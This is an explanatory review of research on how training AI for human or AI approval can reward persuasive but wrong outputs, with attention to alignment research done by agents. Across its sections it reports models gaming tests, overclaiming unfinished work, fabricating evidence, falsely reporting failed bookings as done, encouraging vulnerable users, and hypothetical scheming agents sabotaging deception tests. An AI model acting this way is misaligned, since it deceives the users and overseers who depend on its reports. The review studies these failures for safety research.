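# Convincing but wrong alignment research from AI trained for approval

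## How training for approval can reward convincing errors

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend and how to tell whether they do. It covers training methods, tests for deception and other unwanted behaviour, tools for reading a model's internal computations, and arguments about what the results imply for more capable models. AI companies and research institutes now give a growing share of this work to research agents, which are AI systems that use tools to write code, run experiments and draft reports.

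Developers train AI systems partly with approval signals, which are rewards that depend on a judge accepting an output rather than on the output being correct. The judge may be a person or another AI. Approval is a decent stand-in for correctness when the judge can tell good work from bad. Otherwise, training may teach a system to produce work that only looks right. In alignment research, that could mean a false safety claim that persuades its readers.

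### What the agents do, and who can check it

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an early stage of automation and cites projects from 2025 and 2026 as examples. At this stage, agents optimise against alignment metrics chosen by people, build test environments, and watch other models' outputs for misbehaviour. People set the direction and decide what to conclude from the evidence. Africa (2026) made a similar distinction in March in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, writing that AI was rapidly automating technical execution, while people still had to turn vague worries into precise questions and choose which questions matter. He thought this unlikely to change within 18 months.

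An agent running an automated red-teaming exercise, in which it tries to provoke another model into misbehaving, has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to put in the write-up. Each choice looks like a detail, but whoever assembles the evidence relies on all of them.

Bowkis and colleagues sort research tasks using a distinction from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for a specified experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Nearly anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, though few could write down the rule. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks,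 human judgment is systematically flawed. Random errors tend to average out over many judgments, but a blind spot that the judges share does not, and a system that earns reward through it thousands of times can learn where it is.

Alignment research has many tasks of this sort because researchers can't safely test what they most want to know, which is whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance. By contrast, someone improving a model's mathematics can train it, run a benchmark and try again. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, suggests that alignment may have few tasks with safe feedback from outcomes, and that this is part of what makes a task fuzzy. Researchers instead use proxies such as honesty tests, readings of a model's internal states and experiments on weaker models. Even when they can measure a proxy precisely,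 they still have to judge what it implies about the model they care about. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful. He gives safe automation "a real shot" because he thinks that automating one type of alignment research first, and doing a great deal of it, could help people safely automate the harder conceptual part.

Expert judgment on such questions can be very noisy. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals, all written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was higher only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence after discussion (68%) and on a final set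 of 92 pairs with wide gaps in score (77%). Because one model wrote all the proposals, many pairs may have been hard to rank simply because they were close in quality. Still, a reward based on one researcher's first impressions of these proposals would reflect little that a second researcher would agree with.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the common way to train a model on human approval. It starts with a model that can already answer questions. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the one they prefer, without recording whether any of the answers is true.

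People cannot read every answer that training will generate, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers adjust it until differences between its numbers predict the human choices, usually through the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r is the score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

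If two answers, A and B, get equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If A leads by one point, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, about 88%. In the last step, the policy update, the model being trained (the "policy") generates new answers and the reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

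Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this update does in the ideal case. An answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(β·r), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. If a model initially endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and every endorsing answer scores one point higher than every correcting one, the share of endorsing answers rises to about 40% at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 2. If correcting answers score one point higher instead, the share falls to about 8% at β = 1. If the model almost never endorses the belief to begin with, the update changes the share very little.

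Optimisation amplifies a bias that the reward model already has. Even when the bias doesn't show up in the average score, a few bad answers with very high scores can outweigh many good answers with decent scores under strong optimisation.

AI feedback replaces the human judge with a model that follows written instructions. This is cheaper, but the reward still depends on a judge's approval. A verifiable reward instead comes from checking the output against a standard of correctness, using a proof checker or unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as specified). Shapira and colleagues argue that if a checker rewards wrong answers, the best interpretation is that someone specified it badly. A reward model that favours wrong answers, however, may accurately reflect what its judges liked.

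### When approval and correctness separate

Approval and quality can both rise while the approved work gets less trustworthy, as in this example with invented numbers. Of 100 research outputs, 70 are correct, and the judge approves all of them. Another 25 contain visible errors, which the judge catches 90% of the time, and 5 contain subtle errors, which the judge catches 20% of the time. Training then corrects 10 of the outputs with visible errors and leaves the other 15 with subtle errors instead.

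| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 70 | 80 |
| Outputs with visible errors | 25 | 0 |
| Outputs with subtle errors | 5 | 20 |
| Approved outputs | 76.5 | 96 |
| Flawed outputs among those approved | 6.5 | 16 |
| Flawed share of approved work | 8.5% | 16.7% |

The model has improved, from 70% correct to 80%, but approval has risen more, from 76.5% to 96%. An approved output is now about twice as likely to be flawed as before. The judge used to reject 23.5 of the 30 flawed outputs and now rejects 4 of 20, so to someone who sees only the judge's decisions, the process appears to have few problems left. Only a comparison with ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the judge, would reveal the flaws the judge misses.

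Training for approval can reward hiding errors even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an output with a visible error has a 10% chance of approval. Fixing the error raises the chance to 100%, a gain of 90 points. Making the error subtle raises it to 80%, a gain of 70 points. Hiding the error therefore gains more than three quarters as much as fixing it, and on a hard task, a way to hide it may be much easier for training to find.

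The outcome depends on how many visible errors training repairs and how many it disguises. If training had repaired twenty of the visible errors and disguised five, the flawed share of approved work would have fallen to 8.2%. With six disguised, it would have risen to 9.0%. At these catch rates, training must turn slightly more than a fifth of the visible errors into subtle ones for the flawed share to rise. The calculation doesn't show whether real training does that, but Wen and colleagues tested it on human evaluators.

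### Five ways for research to mislead

A flawed AI-written result can have quite different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

An honest error is a mistake that isn't biased towards a more welcome or impressive result. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer may not think to look for it.

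Sycophancy is shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants, against the evidence. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five AI assistants for comments on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. The assistants were more positive about the same text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. A researcher who asks for comments on her own experimental design could get similarly biased feedback. Changing an answer under pressure counts as sycophancy here only if the new answer is wrong. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, challenged three 2024 models on mathematics and medical questions, arguing for the right answer when the model had been wrong and for a wrong one when it had been right. The models moved from wrong to right in 43.5% of cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%.

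Overclaiming is stating a conclusion more strongly than the work supports, or reporting unfinished work as finished. It can happen even when the user has expressed no opinion. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes AIs that stop early and claim to be done, or leave out problems they ran into, mostly on larger and harder tasks. A typical case would be an agent that runs four of ten planned experiments and reports that "the experiments confirm the hypothesis". Greenblatt's description is based on his own experience with the systems, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how often it occurs.

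An AI games an automatic test when it passes a program's check without doing the task behind it. This doesn't involve human approval, so verifiable rewards don't remove every problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, when given coding tasks that were impossible to complete, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. In alignment research, an agent could similarly raise a model's score on an honesty benchmark by training it on the benchmark's own questions.

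Deliberate sabotage is the only one of the five that requires a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming agent might design a deception test for its successor and leave out the situations where the successor would deceive.

If a report leaves out a failed run, the cause could be an oversight, an overclaim or sabotage, and readers often can't tell which from the report alone. But the distinction matters, because a developer could correctly establish that an agent has no hidden goal and still receive misleading research from it.

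### What judges turn out to reward

Sharma and colleagues, who studied the AI assistants of 2023, found evidence in real training data that people do not always prefer the more truthful response. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers used a statistical model to predict the human choice from these labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of being chosen. The effect was not large, since no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

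They also compared convincing falsehoods with true corrections. For each of 266 misconceptions, they sampled 4,096 answers agreeing with the user and kept the one that a reward model rated best. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored this answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. This comparison was uneven, because the sycophantic answer was polished and detailed while the correction was terse. A fairer comparison used corrections that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model usually scored these higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

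Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of several ordinary answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds measured. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training probably contributed. The most telling result comes from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, choosing the best of 4,096 of its answers with the Claude 2 reward model still gave a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced that to about 25%, so the reward model often scored sycophantic answers above truthful ones that were available.

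Shapira and colleagues offer a reason for such mixed results. For each of a set of questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the responses with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of N responses made agreement more common on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the rest. Whether optimisation helps or harms would then depend on the mix of prompts.

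More recent evidence weakens the broad claim that people simply reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three preference datasets. In the Anthropic dataset, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right. On false moral or interpersonal claims, however, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement seems to depend heavily on who judges and under what instructions. The study examined the labels and trained no model on them,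 so it doesn't show how far rewarding even warranted agreement might teach a model to agree in general.

AI judges can introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric gave credit to responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model against each of 20 such rubrics, and against a matching rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% under the rubrics that stressed the value and 36.9% under their opposites, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 at step 10. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they looked likely to cause trouble; 20 values chosen at random produced gaps in both directions. But it came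 from ordinary-sounding instructions that a developer might well have written in good faith.

Current models also fall well short of expert taste in safety research. Baig and colleagues found that the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the label 60% of the time on the 92 proposal pairs, compared with 77% for other researchers. Every other model they tried was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

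## An experiment on whether human feedback teaches models to mislead

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. In what they called unintended sophistry, a model gets better at convincing judges without becoming more correct, though nobody trained it to mislead. Most earlier experiments had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing them to deceive people or training them to write malicious code. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, published the paper in 2025. That December, three researchers who had tried to build on the experiment reported that its training code failed to give the models most of the information they needed.

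### The tasks, the rewards and the judges

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a benchmark of difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. Since both tasks have known answers, the researchers could check whether the judges' verdicts were right.

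The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on public votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated a human judge with automatic tests. People checking programs in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). The programming run therefore shows what a model learns from an imitation of a hurried judge, not from people's actual approval.

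Real people then judged outputs for 250 questions per task, from both before and after training. For reading, 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Reading the whole passage would take about 15 minutes, so they could only search it. For programming, 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced each output.

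| | Reading, reward from verdicts on similar arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, false positives (wrong outputs that judges approved) rose by 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60% in both cases. Correctness barely changed. In the run with Chatbot Arena rewards, reading accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, which is what guessing between two options would give.

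Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. After the model was trained, 71% and 76% of judges made more errors in the two reading runs, as did nine of the ten programming judges, so the effect did not come from a few gullible judges. It did not come from reduced effort either, since judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers trained models on ground truth instead of imitation approval, accuracy improved and the share of wrong outputs that judges approved rose much less.

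### How the wrong outputs became convincing

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. On a question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model backed the wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and a judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. In other cases, it picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could fool even a judge who looked them up. It also argued more consistently. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error.

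The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the judges devised, although it had never seen those tests. Its programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on testing and less on reading the code. For one problem, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the judge recognized it as wrong because its clear layout exposed a faulty function. The judge approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8%. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that experienced programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

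Wen and colleagues then tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had scored 99.3% at identifying bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model, where chance is 50%. It did little better than chance on the model they had trained themselves. A detector that catches deception that was deliberately built in may therefore miss errors that training has accidentally made persuasive.

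### What the training code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, planned to extend the experiment to AI feedback and began by rerunning the reading task with the original code. As in the original experiment, reward rose while accuracy fell. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. They then checked the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released and found that it answered B 88.5% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known this.

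This led them to read the code, where they found that it cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The exact figure depends on GPT-4o's judgment, but a model given only the first tenth of a story will often miss the relevant part.

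The reward models received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but not the story, so they could not check a quotation or tell whether the answer fitted the text. If right and wrong answers seem equally good without the story, they earn about the same reward. Under the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for the ideal update, training would then leave the mix of right and wrong answers roughly unchanged and make well-argued answers of both kinds more common. Approval would therefore be expected to rise while accuracy stayed flat.

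The programming run had milder flaws. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions at 384 tokens and limited the model's programs to the same length, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming effect.

### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with a general reward model and three main changes. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the policy (the model being trained). They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also changed the prompts, so that the policy reasoned before answering and the reward model received clearer instructions on how to judge. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy increased from 49% to 72%.

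To find out how much the stories mattered, the critics kept the new model and prompts but again shortened the policy's stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories greatly affected what training could teach. But even without them, accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so the result did not meet the critics' definition of reward hacking.

That second finding conflicts with the critique's summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing and shortened stories. Restoring those flaws did not bring the reward hacking back, so the newer model or the new prompts must have contributed, and the critics did not test them separately. Their definition is also narrower than the original concern of Wen and colleagues, which was that approval would rise without a matching rise in correctness. That can happen without accuracy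 falling, for example if a model stays at chance while its arguments earn more reward.

The new prompts may have mattered more than their place on the list suggests. They told the policy that a fact-checker would mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Inventing evidence was one of the main ways the original model fooled people. Giving the judge a quotation checker is a good idea, but it improves the judge rather than fixing a bug. The corrected run therefore can't show that full stories alone would have stopped the fabrication.

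The critique also gives two starting accuracies, with a rise from 49% to 72% in a footnote and from 36% to 70% in the appendix. Guessing would score well above 36%, which suggests that some early answers were incomplete and did not count as either option. According to the appendix, early in training the policy sometimes ran out of space before it reached its answer, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish. Still, 70% is far above chance, so the model must also have learned to use the story.

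The critics tested only one of the three original settings and used no human judges. Each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and they had the resources for only one run at a time. They argue that a model must learn to exploit its reward model before it can learn to exploit people, so the effect on people should disappear too. This argument is plausible, but they did not measure the effect on people.

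One of the original results is also evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument, that a policy shown too little of the story could improve its reward only by hacking the reward model. Accuracy rose when Wen and colleagues trained on ground truth. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could still become more accurate, perhaps by learning which answers tend to be right for this type of question.

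### The reply, and what remains of the result

The researchers who ran the original experiment replied in a section of the critique's LessWrong version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025). They said they had deliberately built the flaws into the reward models but had not intended the model to deceive human judges. They had neither instructed it to deceive nor trained it on examples of deception. They defended the experiment's realism by saying that common training software cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who do not have time to check a long article.

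Their case on intent is fairly good, since a reward that a model can exploit is different from an instruction to exploit it. Their defence of the setup's realism is less convincing. One of their reward models relied on verdicts from an earlier experiment whose judges had no time limit. Those judges could not read the whole story either, but they had other help, including debates between models and a tool for verifying quotations. Cutting the policy's own text is harder to defend as an imitation of weak supervision, because it has nothing to do with the judge and takes away the policy's chance to earn approval honestly.

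The reply also called the experiment a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately build with a flaw so they can study it. The paper had presented its setup as standard practice and contrasted it with model organism work. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that neither he nor the researchers who cited the experiment had read it as a model organism.

The measurements of human judges still hold after the critique, and Chandna and colleagues do not dispute them. Judges who could consult the passage, and who earned more for being right, approved many more wrong answers from the trained model. But the reading task no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF caused this increase, because a developer who noticed that most training questions were unanswerable would fix them. The programming result is better supported, although its reward came from two easy tests and no one has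 rerun the experiment with the text limits removed.

Neither team tested the setup most like AI-written research, where the model has all the evidence and the judge sees only the write-up. The policy and the reward model both lacked the evidence in the original experiment, and both had it in the corrected run. A research agent has usually read its own logs and failed runs, but the person approving its report may have read neither. Access to the truth helps a model earn approval honestly only if the judge can recognise the truth.

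### Training on users' reactions

Experiments on user feedback come closer to this condition. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed products optimised for users' reactions. They distinguish this from standard RLHF, where paid annotators give the feedback. Carroll, one of the three critics, had co-led an experiment on user feedback a year earlier.

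For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. In the booking conversations, the assistant's booking tool failed, but the user could not see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

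Williams and colleagues also ran the conversations about personal problems with a mixed population in which only 2% of users were vulnerable, meaning they would reward the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Because the vulnerable users were so few, an average over all conversations would hardly show the problem.

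In ordinary RLHF, a model usually can't target individual annotators in this way, as it can users, because it has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. An agent that works for one researcher and has access to her notes and earlier comments is in a position more like the assistant's with its users.

The researchers' remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having a second model remove conversations it judged harmful before the assistant trained on them stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant learned instead to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot. The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

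No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. They describe the setup for risky choices as unrealistic. They also cited the human study by Wen and colleagues to support the credibility of their simulations, but a critique that Carroll helped to write has since weakened that support. The experiment is good evidence that training can teach a model to find and exploit a weakness in its judges when one exists, but it doesn't establish how common such weaknesses are among real users.

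A newer study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), controls more carefully what the model knows. It tested a shopping assistant that had facts about products, while the user could see only the price. The study compared Llama 3 before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, and used another model to classify what the assistant said about the feature the user wanted. When the assistant's information showed that the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When its information did not cover the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

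When the product lacked the feature, the assistant had been given that fact, so its false claims had a different source from the reading model's. When its information did not cover the feature, it could have told the user that the information was missing. Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions as a rough measure of what it believed. They concluded that training had mainly made it less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. This result supports the general concern better than the reading task does, because the model could have been honest and training made it less so. But the reward was a shopper's immediate satisfaction, and a shopper who has not yet received a product has almost no way to check claims about it, whereas the reader of a research report can at least ask for the data.

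All the models trained in these experiments had at most 27 billion parameters and were released in 2024 or earlier. The experiments can show that the incentive affects models in practice, but not how strongly it affects the much more capable agents that developers now use for research.

### What the reviewers could have seen

ICLR's reviewers accepted the original paper even though it did not clearly describe each model's inputs. The critics' claim that it never mentions the missing information is slightly too strong, because a table in the appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the story is not among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a careful reader could easily have taken the table for shorthand. The paper does not mention the shortened stories.

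The one visible warning was that the reading model scored about as well as a coin toss. That could have meant that the task was hard for a small model, and the paper focused on how people judged the answers. Counting how often the model chose each letter would have revealed more, as would printing a few training examples in full, which takes minutes and needs no special expertise.

Nothing here suggests that Wen and colleagues hid anything. They released their code and starting model, and the critics could not have found the problem without them. Correction was still slow, as Chandna and colleagues first contacted the first author in late 2024 and published their findings in December 2025. ICLR's site now lists the critique. In the meantime, other researchers had built the result into their own arguments. The post for *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical study of RLHF with evaluators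 who see only part of the situation, describes the experiment as the work closest to its own.

This study shows that a reviewer who has only the write-up may be unable to find a flaw that determines what the result means. An AI agent that writes both the training code and the paper could make the same omission without meaning to mislead, and a judge who rewarded the paper for clarity and persuasiveness would not penalise it. People designed and reviewed the study, so it is not evidence of how often AI-written research would contain similar flaws.

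AI may also make this kind of checking easier. The commenter on the LessWrong post asked Anthropic's Fable 5 to look for bugs in the original code. It found the shortened inputs and some possible faults in the training algorithm, which he had not verified. The main problem was already public by then, so this was an easier test than finding it unprompted. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards for misalignment research, proposes graded levels of evidence and a diagnostic checklist. For experiments like this one, such a checklist could usefully include a complete example of what the policy, the reward model and the human judge each received.

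## How polish, confidence and apparent authority sway judges

A model trained for approval can exploit only the weaknesses its judges have. One way to find those weaknesses is to keep the substance of a text fixed, change how it looks or sounds, and see whether the judges' verdict changes. Psychologists ran such tests on human readers years before chatbots became common, and their results suggest which weaknesses a model might learn to exploit in readers of research reports.

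### Equations and brain talk

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether readers rate research more highly when it includes meaningless mathematics. He recruited 200 American adults online, all with a postgraduate degree. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among a foraging people and one on how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One of the two abstracts, picked at random, ended with an added sentence that presented an equation as a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols did not correspond to anything in either abstract.

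The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference consistent with chance. It scored 6.6 points higher among readers from the humanities and social sciences, and 13.9 points higher among those from other fields such as education. These average differences are small compared with the variation between readers (a standard deviation of 21 points), so an added equation would seldom make obviously bad work pass, but it could change the verdict on borderline work.

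The kind of reader who was impressed matters more than the size of the effect. Both papers were social science, yet readers with humanities and social science degrees were among those impressed. Experience reading research didn't help either, since the equation impressed people who had read over 100 reports at least as much as people who had read 10 to 100. Knowing mathematics seems to have protected readers, though Eriksson did not test that directly and the groups may differ in other ways. Readers who can't follow an equation may also reasonably take it as a sign that somebody worked hard on it, but it is a weaker sign when a writer can produce equations with almost no effort.

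In a better-known experiment from 2008, Weisberg and colleagues showed people explanations of psychological phenomena, some padded with irrelevant facts about the brain. Non-experts found the padded versions more satisfying, but neuroscience experts found them no better, or even worse. Critics offered a different reason for the result. As an article in The Psychologist pointed out, some of the explanations were circular, and the extra text may have hidden the circularity. For a research report, that possibility is at least as worrying as undeserved prestige, because padding could hide a gap in an argument on any subject.

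The finding has held up in a weaker form. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, a 2015 follow-up by Weisberg's group, lists one exact replication and two studies that found the same effect with mock news articles. It also found that people preferred longer explanations, so part of the appeal may be length. Brain pictures appear to add very little persuasive power. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people after failing to build on an earlier positive result, and found almost no effect. Psych Safety's summary, *Replicating the 'Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations' Effect*, reports that a 2024 replication of the text experiment found a modest effect, and that readers were better at telling good explanations from bad than the original study had suggested.

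Claimed authority can sway judges even when the text stays the same. Eriksson cites earlier studies in which the prestige of an author or institution influenced judgments of research quality. An AI agent's report may carry the name of a well-known laboratory, which could have the same effect.

### Confident wording hides factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied this question in AI-written text in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, with hidden instructions about tone, such as to be cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd-workers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each output contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate.

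| Instruction on tone | Factual errors according to crowd-workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd-workers wrongly judged the authoritative outputs to have fewer errors than the cautious ones. By the researchers' count, authoritative outputs contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but crowd-workers reported errors in them less than a third as often. The instructions also changed the substance of the answers, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers rated 300 outputs themselves, or about 60 per instruction if they divided them evenly (they also varied how complex the language was), so their error rates are rough estimates, but crowd-workers clearly missed most of the errors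 in confident text.

Polish may sway readers partly because they form a general impression first and mark individual errors to fit it. When Hosking and colleagues showed participants an answer to the wrong question, the participants rightly called it irrelevant but also marked it down for factual accuracy, which does not depend on the question. Conversely, a reader who likes a polished report may look less hard for mistakes.

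Other crowd-workers gave the outputs an overall score, the kind of judgment developers use as a training signal. These scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and a refusal to answer lowered them much more than a factual error did. People also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive. Llama 2, the model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of perceived quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary, since the models differed in many other ways.

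### What current reward models still reward

Developers have known about several of these biases for years and tried to remove them from reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard ranking, and found that most of the biases were still there.

The hedging test used questions with known answers and changed only the opening words. One version began "The answer is", and the other began with an admission of not being entirely sure. All five reward models scored a confident wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A research agent trained with such a reward model would lose reward for writing "we are not sure this result would replicate", even when that is the most useful sentence in the report.

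Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers can introduce another bias. An older reward model did no better than chance at picking right answers to school mathematics problems over wrong ones of similar length, but it did much better when the right answer was padded out to more than twice the length. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the bias towards length, had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a related danger, that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another. It cites an experiment in which a model was optimised to exploit only a reward model's bias towards length, or only its bias towards sycophancy, and in either case its answers became both longer and more sycophantic.

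Agreement with the user has proved harder to remove. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models then sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. They also gave slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. This effect was weak on average (a correlation of about 0.1) but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings, so a model could gain a little reward for a familiar style.

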